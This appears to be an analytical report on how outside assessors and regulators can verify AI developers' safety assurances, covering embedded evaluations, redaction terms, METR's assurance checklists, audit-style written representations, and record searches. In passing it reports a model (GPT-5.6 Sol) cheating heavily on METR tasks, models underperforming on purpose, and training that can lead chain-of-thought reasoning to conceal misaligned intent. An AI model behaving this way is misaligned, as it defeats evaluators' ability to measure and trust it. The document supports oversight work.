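Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the work has "scoped rules of access". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes some of those rules. Apollo can examine relevant code, datasets and training results, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the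 information is unfavourable. Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, but can suggest names.

METR's assessment bears most directly on the August assurances. OpenAI had then put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and METR is now examining OpenAI's largest such run to date, which may well be the same one. METR's task is to look for misbehaviour, but it can sample saved versions of the model and records from training. If those carry reliable dates, METR might be able to tell when the run was and wasn't active. That would be useful evidence of past conduct, though it would not show who ordered the restart or on what conditions.

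In the planned follow-on, Transluce would receive information on how test results inform OpenAI's decisions to release models, according to OpenAI's description as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. An assessor with that information could perhaps notice that OpenAI had released a model against its own test results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the details of the follow-on are not final.

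Transluce's present terms also allow it to see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but bar it from publishing results about that model. Readers of the public report will therefore learn nothing about internal models, the kind behind the July break-in. However, OpenAI must let the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. The committee will be able to tell if the unredacted findings contradict OpenAI's public statements.

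### Altman's pledge and the November terms

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access", an assurance outsiders can compare with the terms that followed. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted much less, which it called an ambitious first step.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx also thinks only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI's descriptions mention conversations with researchers for more than two of the assessors, so that number is open to dispute. Slack access matters more for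 detecting plans, because a change of plan often shows up in ordinary conversation before it appears in any formal record.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of assessors, but observed that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the criticism most relevant to internal plans, and the published scopes support it. METR might find evidence about a commitment while looking for misaligned behaviour, but nobody has the task of searching for it.

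OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That can be true even if assessors have much less access than employees, since source code and unfinished models are sensitive and most outsiders never see them.

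OpenAI also calls the November agreements a first phase, so it can maintain that it is still working to keep Altman's promise. Critics suspect that the company has quietly dropped it. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access, and said that no colleague could give a good answer when asked why such talks were necessary after Altman's public commitment. If Balesni's account is right, the people negotiating the terms may never have been told to carry out the promise. However, Balesni had just left the company in a dispute and saw only part of the negotiations.

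An assessor could settle some of this by asking OpenAI which parts of an employee's access it still intends to grant, to whom and by when. If OpenAI says Slack will remain closed, readers can judge the pledge on that basis.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers' main fear is that their secrets will reach rivals. Reuters reported that both companies worried embedded assessors might carry proprietary information to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since METR has dealings with both companies and a training detail could be very valuable to either.

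Both measures make plans harder to detect. An employee who wants to mention a changed instruction is unlikely to do so with a company observer in the room. A ban on simultaneous placements is easier to accept if it applies to individuals, because different METR employees can still work at different companies. If it applied to whole organisations, developers would soon run short of qualified assessors.

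Security is a second argument against giving assessors access to all internal systems, because an intruder who stole an assessor's credentials could then reach as much as an employee can. To reduce both dangers, Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team might read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI tools might summarise documents that nobody outside should read in full.

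There is less reason to keep directives secret than designs. To check the March assurance, an assessor needs to know who authorised what, when and under what conditions. None of this reveals how to build a model. A restart date can still be commercially sensitive, because a rival could use it to guess when a product will launch. But the assessor can keep the date confidential and publish only that a plan in force allows a restart without approval.

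The search for the directive is harder to confine in this way. Someone reading executives' messages to find one order will also see salaries, negotiations and research secrets. A developer could object to that in good faith, and the assessor might have to accept a search limited to certain people and weeks.

### Control over the report

Giving assessors access does little for the public if the developer can rewrite their findings. Amodei had said that assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's discussions with some assessors had moved on by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto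 METR's findings.

Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that assessors it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text, and that it normally redacted confidential information but let assessors disclose any major redactions. The accounts may be compatible, because a company could ask for strict control in one draft contract and not in another. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an assessor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but what an assessor can publish under them depends a good deal on how the developer defines "confidential".

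Redaction can distort a report even when every remaining sentence is true. Suppose an assessor writes that a developer stopped its run on 1 March and that a directive of 20 March allows the developer to restart it without approval. If the developer removes the part about the directive as confidential planning information, readers will learn that the run stopped but not that it could restart. The assessor needs at least the right to say that the redaction changed what readers can conclude.

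Several arrangements let assessors say whether restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce may say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Apollo can explain how redactions limit both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* opens by stating that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Such statements help readers judge how far to trust the public version without revealing what is missing. Readers have to rely on the assessor's honesty for these statements, as they do for the rest of the report.

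Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, a restriction that goes beyond ordinary redaction.

The developer can also influence a report through its timing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw, since publishing too early could help attackers. But with a changed plan, if the assessor reports the directive to the leadership on 25 March and has to wait a month to publish, the leadership can correct it or restart the run before the public hears anything. A correction would be welcome, but the report should still record that the directive existed. If a restart may be days away, the assessor needs a much shorter delay, agreed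 before the work begins.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The sharpest dispute over independence concerns Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic named as its first embedded assessor. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture was already its business partner. The two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 that includes a jointly run business group. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 researchers have since signed, calls for assessors with no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture appears to fail.

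Nobody has shown that the relationship has influenced a finding. The worry is that a harsh report might lose Accenture business unrelated to the assessment. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that assessors are useful only if people can trust what they report, and that independence is critical. Anthropic concedes that standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Brundage and colleagues would require funding from a source other than the audited company only at the third level and above. By their standard, an audit the company pays for directly can still be useful, but the direct payment is a reason not to rely on it to uncover deliberate deception.

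Unpaid assessors also risk losing access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of compute, approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that assessors know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed other than the non-public information OpenAI redacted.

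In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes a safeguard that nonprofits have written for themselves: AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an assessor, and that it cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. Bak-Coleman also calls the evaluations captured, but these loopholes show only that a conflict of interest could go unnoticed, not that one has changed a result. METR and Redwood's own account does support the complaint about future access.

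Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work for OpenAI. He cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. His description seems fair, since the main audience for the work is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make models safer, but outsiders should not count Goodfire as a fourth independent check on OpenAI's statements.

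### What the law can compel

An embedded assessor works by agreement with the developer. Public authorities can demand answers, and a false answer may be expensive or even criminal.

The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific powers. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand technical access, including to source code. Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

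An evaluation under Article 92 covers a model, but the Commission could use Article 91 to request an internal plan if the plan concerned one of the Act's duties, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. It would have a weaker case for requesting plans about a research run that never led to a product, because the duties concern models that companies place on the European market. The Commission would also have to know what to request, since a company could evade a general question about safety far more easily than a demand for all directives about one named run between two dates.

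In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers. It can compel companies to produce documents, answer written questions and give testimony, so its general powers are well suited to finding plans. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The FTC can also act against false statements to the public when they are deceptive commercial practices, but a first case often ends with an order to stop, and civil penalties follow only if the company breaks the order. The commission might also struggle to show that an announcement about a paused training run misled consumers in a way that affected their choices.

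California's SB 53 addresses such announcements more directly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single audit at the second level would cost roughly as much, so the penalty alone would hardly deter a leading developer. The law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and to report how far they involved them in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to hire an outside assessor.

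OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its safety framework under California's SB 53. The law protects promises in such a framework more firmly than other statements, so an outsider who wants a promise to last should ask the developer to include it in the framework.

SB 53 gives the state no general right to read a developer's plans, but the state can obtain them through a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the case proceeds, the state can demand internal messages and question executives under oath, as Musk's lawyers did. This usually takes many months, so it can show what a company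 planned but will seldom give warning of a restart.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also lets the state's attorney general sue over false statements and missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it mainly requires developers to publish and report, and does not place an assessor where decisions are made.

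The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026, calls for independent evaluation. It is one page long and does not specify how the reviews should work, what assessors may see or who may publish the results. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. This is probably true, because the accord sets no minimum for access and is therefore easy to satisfy.

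## What a developer's written answers can prove

The easiest way to check an assurance is to question the developer and keep the written answers. *Reassurance-based verification* is checking that relies mainly on such answers. A company can agree to it without giving anyone access to its systems, and METR used it for several models before Anthropic offered employee-like access.

In the March example, the assessor might write on 25 March to ask whether any plan provides for a restart without approval. An honest leadership with no such plan would answer no. A chief executive who had never heard of the 20 March directive would also answer no, and a leadership that had issued it quite possibly would too.

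### METR's assurance checklist

METR introduced what it calls an assurance checklist in 2025, when it tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it. METR had measured what the model could do and had searched its written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. Both results could mislead if OpenAI knew something that METR didn't, such as a tool that made the model far more capable. So METR used the checklist to ask OpenAI to confirm the assumptions behind the results. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence that the results were not misleading.

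The public could not judge those answers. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said in an online comment that the published report left out the checklist's exact wording and some other details. Sato added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR did publish the questions it put to Anthropic later that summer, which appear in full in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). There are ten assumptions. For each one, Anthropic had to indicate whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. Some examples:

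- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability relevant to Anthropic's safety thresholds.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests at any point in training, and the company had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally.
- Researchers knew of nothing else essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities might be.

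The last of these would be very hard to prove false, because it depends on what unnamed researchers "would consider essential". It is still useful, because a company that has confirmed it cannot later explain an omission by saying nobody asked.

All ten assumptions concern the model and METR's access to it, not the company's plans. An assessor who wants to check plans can use the same method but has to write new questions.

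METR attributes the answers to Anthropic as a company and does not name anyone who gave them. METR could not publish the answers, or even disclose which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

METR published more information when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model for programming, including a table that matched METR's assumptions with summaries of OpenAI's statements. In two statements about its own conduct, OpenAI said that it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that it did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. An assessor with access to permissions and logs could check both. METR wrote that it had not independently verified any of the statements and was assuming they were true.

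The table also lets readers compare the wording of METR's assumptions with that of OpenAI's statements. METR assumed that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information. OpenAI stated that there had been no *direct* training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, which does not rule out indirect pressure. The narrower wording may come from METR's summary, but an assessor should ask about such a difference. For another assumption, the table records only that OpenAI shared confidential information, with no statement.

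### The answer that Anthropic corrected

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Part of the argument concerned the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. People and automated monitors can check this text for signs of bad intentions, but training can make it unreliable evidence. For example, a model that is penalised during training for writing about cheating may stop writing about it but continue to cheat.

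The official review began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft with a small team at METR and let the team question staff in a joint Slack channel. METR then sent the checklist. In its first response, Anthropic indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought.

METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including the extent of this pressure. Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible after all. It revised parts of its report, and later published information about the pressure when it released another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. METR attributed the original mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic, so some people there may have known things about the training that those who completed the checklist did not.

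The corrected answer supported one of METR's three remaining significant criticisms, that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals without ever writing about them. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. If the model had been more capable, the same correction might have changed METR's conclusion.

The follow-up question was useful. METR's request for detail led Anthropic, a cooperative company, to look again, find its own mistake and report it. But Anthropic, not METR, discovered the training pressure. If the people who answered had known about the pressure and wanted to conceal it, they could have repeated that it was negligible and added a plausible paragraph of detail.

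Two of the other follow-ups show how much the review depended on Anthropic's good faith. Anthropic sent estimates of how much more *effective compute* (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but METR could not directly verify them. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

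Follow-up questions make lying somewhat riskier, because a document or an employee might contradict any extra detail. But the assessor needs access to those documents and employees, and METR had managed to interview only one employee about the answers by the time it published.

Follow-up questions can reduce the number of false answers while raising the share that are deliberate. Suppose that 100 developers have given false answers, 60 by mistake and 40 on purpose, and that follow-up questions lead 45 of the mistaken ones to correct themselves but none of the liars. Of the 55 false answers that remain, 40 are deliberate, or 73%, compared with 40% at the start. An assessor who has just watched several companies honestly correct themselves may feel more trusting even though most of the remaining false answers are lies.

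### A survey of sixteen employees

A second correction came about in much the same way in 2026. Anthropic had judged it very unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic wrote that none believed the model met the threshold.

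Five of the 16 employees had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR judged the original sentence inaccurate because 15 employees had put the chance below 50% and one had not given a direct answer.

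Even the accurate version is weaker than it sounds. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have chosen the same option. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%. It also worried that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, though it had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard. METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

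METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, not because of the survey. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely only on the evidence Anthropic presented. In its separate review of the model's sabotage risk, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

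Outsiders can confirm a company's answers about a released model by using the model, but they have no similar way to confirm its answers about an internal plan until the company carries the plan out.

### Questionnaires at four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR questioned Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, but they received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

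To judge whether monitors could depend on the chain of thought, METR used the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) also lists other evidence, including information about the models' design, tests of how well the models performed without written reasoning, and experiments on how misleading such reasoning can be. Using an assurance as one piece of evidence is much sounder than treating it as proof. But the word "intentionally" weakens the assurance, because a company could sincerely make this statement even if its training had put unintended pressure on the reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic first reported that such pressure was negligible, then found that there might have been more.

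Any participant could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Since METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave this approval, a company could apparently have read an unfavourable assessment of itself and then withdrawn. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left. If one did, the published findings could be accurate about the other four and still make the industry look better than it was.

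METR wrote that its dependence on strong working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Companies had some interesting supporting details removed, and the report does not mark these removals because METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

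Leaving out a claim one cannot defend is ordinary good practice. Leaving out evidence as irrelevant is more worrying for anyone looking for gaps between a developer's assurances and its plans, because METR's core assessment concerned whether AI agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Evidence that a company's managers had quietly changed an announced schedule could be unflattering but irrelevant to that question. An assessor comparing assurances with plans would have to treat the same evidence as the main finding.

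The risk of not being invited back explains METR's caution better than payment does. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models.

OpenAI gave METR updated answers to key claims from the same questionnaire for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Reusing the questions is sensible because an assessor can compare the new answers with the old ones and ask what has changed. METR listed the answers among the material OpenAI supplied but did not publish them.

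In that evaluation METR had less evidence of its own than usual. It normally estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on test scores OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

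OpenAI also had to review and approve the published account. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What financial auditors do with management's word

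Financial auditors also have to ask managers about things that only managers know. Managers confirm their answers in a signed letter of *written representations*. Under the Australian standard, AUASB's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018), which conforms to the international standard ISA 580, these letters are necessary evidence, but they "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own" about any matter they cover. Even if a letter is reliable, the auditor can't do less checking elsewhere because of it.

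American auditors have worked under a similar rule. An older standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, describes management's representations as part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for audit procedures. According to the SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, however, PCAOB inspectors have faulted some auditors for responding to a risk of fraud only by making inquiries.

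The letter is still worth having. An auditor cannot conclude that management has handed over all the relevant information without asking whether it has. A written request may also make managers think harder than a spoken question would. Above all, a refusal is informative, and the auditor must discuss it with management and reconsider management's integrity. If management will not state that it has met its responsibility for the accounts, or that it has supplied everything it agreed to supply, the auditor must decline to give any opinion on them. An AI assessor could adopt the same rule and issue no clean report to a developer that will not sign.

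Accounting standards deal with intentions too, because the correct way to value an investment can depend on what managers plan to do with it. AUASB suggests that the auditor consider whether the company has carried out its stated intentions in the past, why it chose this course, whether it is able to pursue that course, and whether any other information is inconsistent with management's claims. For the March developer, the assessor would look at earlier halts, the commercial cost of waiting, the state of the chips and saved weights, and any sign of a directive. Ability is the least useful of these here, since the March developer can restart as easily as it can wait.

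The auditor also has to obtain the letter as close as practicable to the date of the audit report, and may need management to update anything it confirmed earlier. In the March example, a letter signed on 5 March would be true, but readers of a report dated 25 March would learn nothing from it about the directive.

AI assessors can expect to get less from these letters than financial auditors do. An auditor can compare a letter with bank statements, invoices and a ledger that the company has to keep anyway. A public company also needs an audit, so refusing to cooperate would harm it, whereas most AI developers can do without an outside assessor.

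### How much an answer should change the odds

To work out how far any piece of evidence should change a belief, the assessor needs to estimate how often it would turn up if there were a gap and how often if there were none. The rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a gap afterwards = odds before × (share of developers with a gap that would produce the evidence ÷ share of developers without one that would)

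Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers have a gap, a 10% chance or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that, when asked, 98% of honest developers and 90% of developers with a gap would give a written assurance. The last two rows of the table assume a check that never raises a false alarm.

| Evidence | Developers without a gap (of 900) | Developers with a gap (of 100) | Chance of a gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
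| The developer gives the assurance | 882 | 90 | 9.3% |
| The developer declines to give it | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| A check that finds half of all gaps finds nothing | 900 | 50 | 5.3% |
| A check that finds 90% of gaps finds nothing | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

The assurance lowers the chance of a gap by less than one percentage point, because it multiplies the odds by 90%/98%, or about 0.92. A mediocre check lowers it far more, because it halves the number of developers with a gap that get through. This would still hold if the checks also raised false alarms about 10% of honest developers, which would make the last two figures 5.8% and 1.2%.

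A refusal to answer changes the odds of a gap between a developer's assurances and its plans much more than an answer does, because honest developers rarely refuse. Even so, 18 of the 28 developers that refuse have no gap, perhaps because their lawyers object to signing anything, so a refusal needs following up.

Asking again does not help much, because a developer willing to lie in the first letter will usually lie in the next nine. The formula can be applied repeatedly only if each answer is new evidence, so it would be a mistake to multiply the odds by 0.92 for each of ten identical assurances and conclude that the chance has fallen to about 4.5%. Weekly confirmations can still reveal a plan that changed after the last honest answer, provided that the developer is still honest when it changes.

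Nobody has measured what share of developers with a gap would sign a false assurance, and the 90% here is a guess. If the true figure were 70%, the assurance would lower the chance of a gap to about 7.3%. But declining to sign would attract attention, so a developer hiding a plan has an obvious reason to sign. Without some further pressure, the figure is unlikely to be low.

### What makes an answer worth more

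A written answer becomes stronger evidence when developers with a gap between their assurances and their plans become less willing to give it, while honest developers remain willing. If 98% of honest developers would sign a letter but only 49% of those with a gap would, a signed letter would be as good as a clean result from a check that finds half of all gaps.

The easiest improvement is to ask more precise questions. If the assessor asks the March leaders whether they intend to honour their announcement, they might say yes and half believe it, because they expect approval to arrive before the restart. If the assessor instead asks whether anyone has issued an instruction since 1 March that provides for a restart without written approval, they have to lie, disclose the directive or decline to answer. The question should also cover spoken instructions; otherwise the leaders could answer truthfully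 by considering only documents.

A precise question does not help if the person who answers has not looked into it. Auditors face this problem when management qualifies a statement with "to the best of its knowledge and belief". Under the AUASB standard, they may accept that wording if the people who sign have the right responsibilities and knowledge, and may ask management to confirm that it made the enquiries it considered appropriate. If a chief executive announced a halt in good faith but the order never reached the engineers, the chief executive could sign a false letter believing it was true. If the letter had to record the date on which the chief executive asked the head of computing infrastructure, the failure would probably be discovered.

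This is also why a named signatory matters. The less someone knows, the more easily they can sign, so a letter from the communications office proves almost nothing. Auditors usually ask people such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), an older British and Irish edition of the same standard, went further and advised that the most critical representations should come from those who oversee management, such as the board. For the March assurance, the assessor might want one signature from the person who can start the run and another from a director, who may know less but will have a reason to ask. An assessor, or later a court, can also question a named person about what they knew.

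*Penalties*, such as those for false statements to regulators, can make people less willing to sign a lie, but only if the truth might come out. They can also deter honest developers from signing. Suppose a severe penalty reduces the share of developers with a gap that sign from 90% to 60%, but also makes lawyers so cautious that the share of honest developers that sign drops from 98% to 70%. A signed letter then lowers the chance of a gap only to 8.7%, barely better than without the penalty. Exempting honest mistakes that the developer promptly corrects would help keep honest developers signing, and would protect a company that did what Anthropic did in 2025.

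Staff who can read the answers provide a check that the signatory cannot control. METR asked Anthropic to make the checklist document accessible to its employees so that they could review the responses. An engineer who reads that the run has stopped, but knows that a restart job is still in the scheduler, can correct an innocent error the same day. If the leadership is lying, the same engineer can expose the lie, provided there is a safe way to tell the assessor. Publishing the answers about who may restart a run would let former employees and contractors check them too.

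A lie is still safest when very few people know the truth. If two executives agree on a restart and tell nobody else, every other employee can read the letter and see nothing wrong with it.

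## Searching internal records for changed instructions

Two executives can agree on a restart in private, but they cannot carry it out alone. Somebody has to reserve chips, reassign engineers, restore the saved weights and find the money, and most of this work leaves records. An assessor who can search those records relies less on the honesty and knowledge of the person who signed a letter.

### Where the directive of 20 March would appear

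Suppose the March developer's leaders decide on 20 March to restart the run on 14 April, whether or not the assessor has approved. The decision might leave the following records.

| Record | How a changed instruction shows | The trail in the March example |
|---|---|---|
| Board and leadership minutes | A new decision, or an old condition that has disappeared | The minutes of 1 March include "after the assessor's approval"; those of 20 March give only a date |
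| Chat messages | Informal orders, often blunter than the minutes | That afternoon the head of research tells the infrastructure manager not to wait for the assessor |
| Task tickets, the entries in software that engineers use to assign work | New tasks, owners and deadlines | On 21 March an engineer receives a ticket to restore the saved weights by 10 April |
| Compute allocations | Chips reserved for a project and a period | On 22 March a manager reserves 8,000 chips from 14 April |
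| Run configurations, the settings that control a training job | Edited settings, with the editor's name and the time | On 23 March somebody deletes the line that requires an approval code before the job can start |
| Budgets | Money moved between projects | On 24 March $30 million moves to training from another department |
| Launch calendars | A release date that is possible only if training resumes | The next model moves from "no date" to September |
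| Edit histories of safety policies | Changes to a condition while it is still in draft | On 25 March a draft replaces "outside approval" with "appropriate review" |

If the directive had required approval before the restart, the ticket, the chip reservation and the budget might look much the same, but the chat message, the deleted line and the policy draft probably would not exist. The assessor should therefore start with records that contain conditions.

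Earlier versions matter as much as current ones. The minutes of 20 March look harmless until the assessor compares them with those of 1 March and notices that the approval is missing. Edit histories also help show whether someone with authority made a change. An engineer who deleted the approval check while fixing a software fault may not have been following a directive.

Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor draws a conclusion about the whole company from one part examined in isolation. Treating a chip reservation as proof of a broken promise would be one such error.

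### Random samples and targeted searches

A large developer produces more documents than an assessor can read. Suppose that it hands over *N* documents, of which *k* would reveal the directive, and the assessor reads *n* chosen at random. Then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If the assessor reads 5,000 of 200,000 documents, each revealing document has a 97.5% chance of going unread. If there are 20 of them, the approximation on the right puts the chance that all go unread at 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, so the assessor has about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

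The assessor would have to read about 28,000 documents to raise that chance to 95%. At a minute each, this would take one person almost 12 working weeks, but the March assurance matched the plan for only 19 days. If only one document reveals the directive, a sample of 5,000 has a 2.5% chance of including it, and the assessor would have to read 190,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding it.

A random sample that reveals nothing can therefore be weak evidence that there is no gap. If one developer in ten has a gap, and a gap leaves 20 revealing documents, finding nothing in a sample of 5,000 lowers the chance of a gap from 10% to 6.3%. If a gap leaves only one revealing document, the chance falls only to 9.8%. The signed letter in the earlier example lowered it to 9.3%, so in that case two weeks of reading would be weaker evidence than the letter.

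A targeted search can do much better. The assessor might select the 12 people who could start, fund or schedule the run, and search only what they wrote or received between 1 and 25 March. Suppose this leaves 4,000 documents, including 15 of the 20 revealing ones. Reading 1,000 of the 4,000 at random gives about a 99% chance of finding at least one revealing document.

But this depends on guessing correctly which terms to search for and whose messages to search. A search for "restart" will miss the messages if the leaders call the project "Heron", and a search of 12 people's messages will miss an order that went through a thirteenth person. A developer that knows the search terms can also avoid using them.

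Random sampling does not depend on such guesses, and it supports a conclusion about the whole set. If a random sample of 5,000 documents turns up nothing, the assessor can be 95% confident that the 200,000 contain no more than about 118 revealing ones. This helps the assessor judge whether staff routinely ignore approval rules, but it does not rule out a single order, which is enough to restart a run. To find a directive, the assessor should spend most of the effort on targeted searches and use a smaller random sample to discover unfamiliar project names and people missing from the list.

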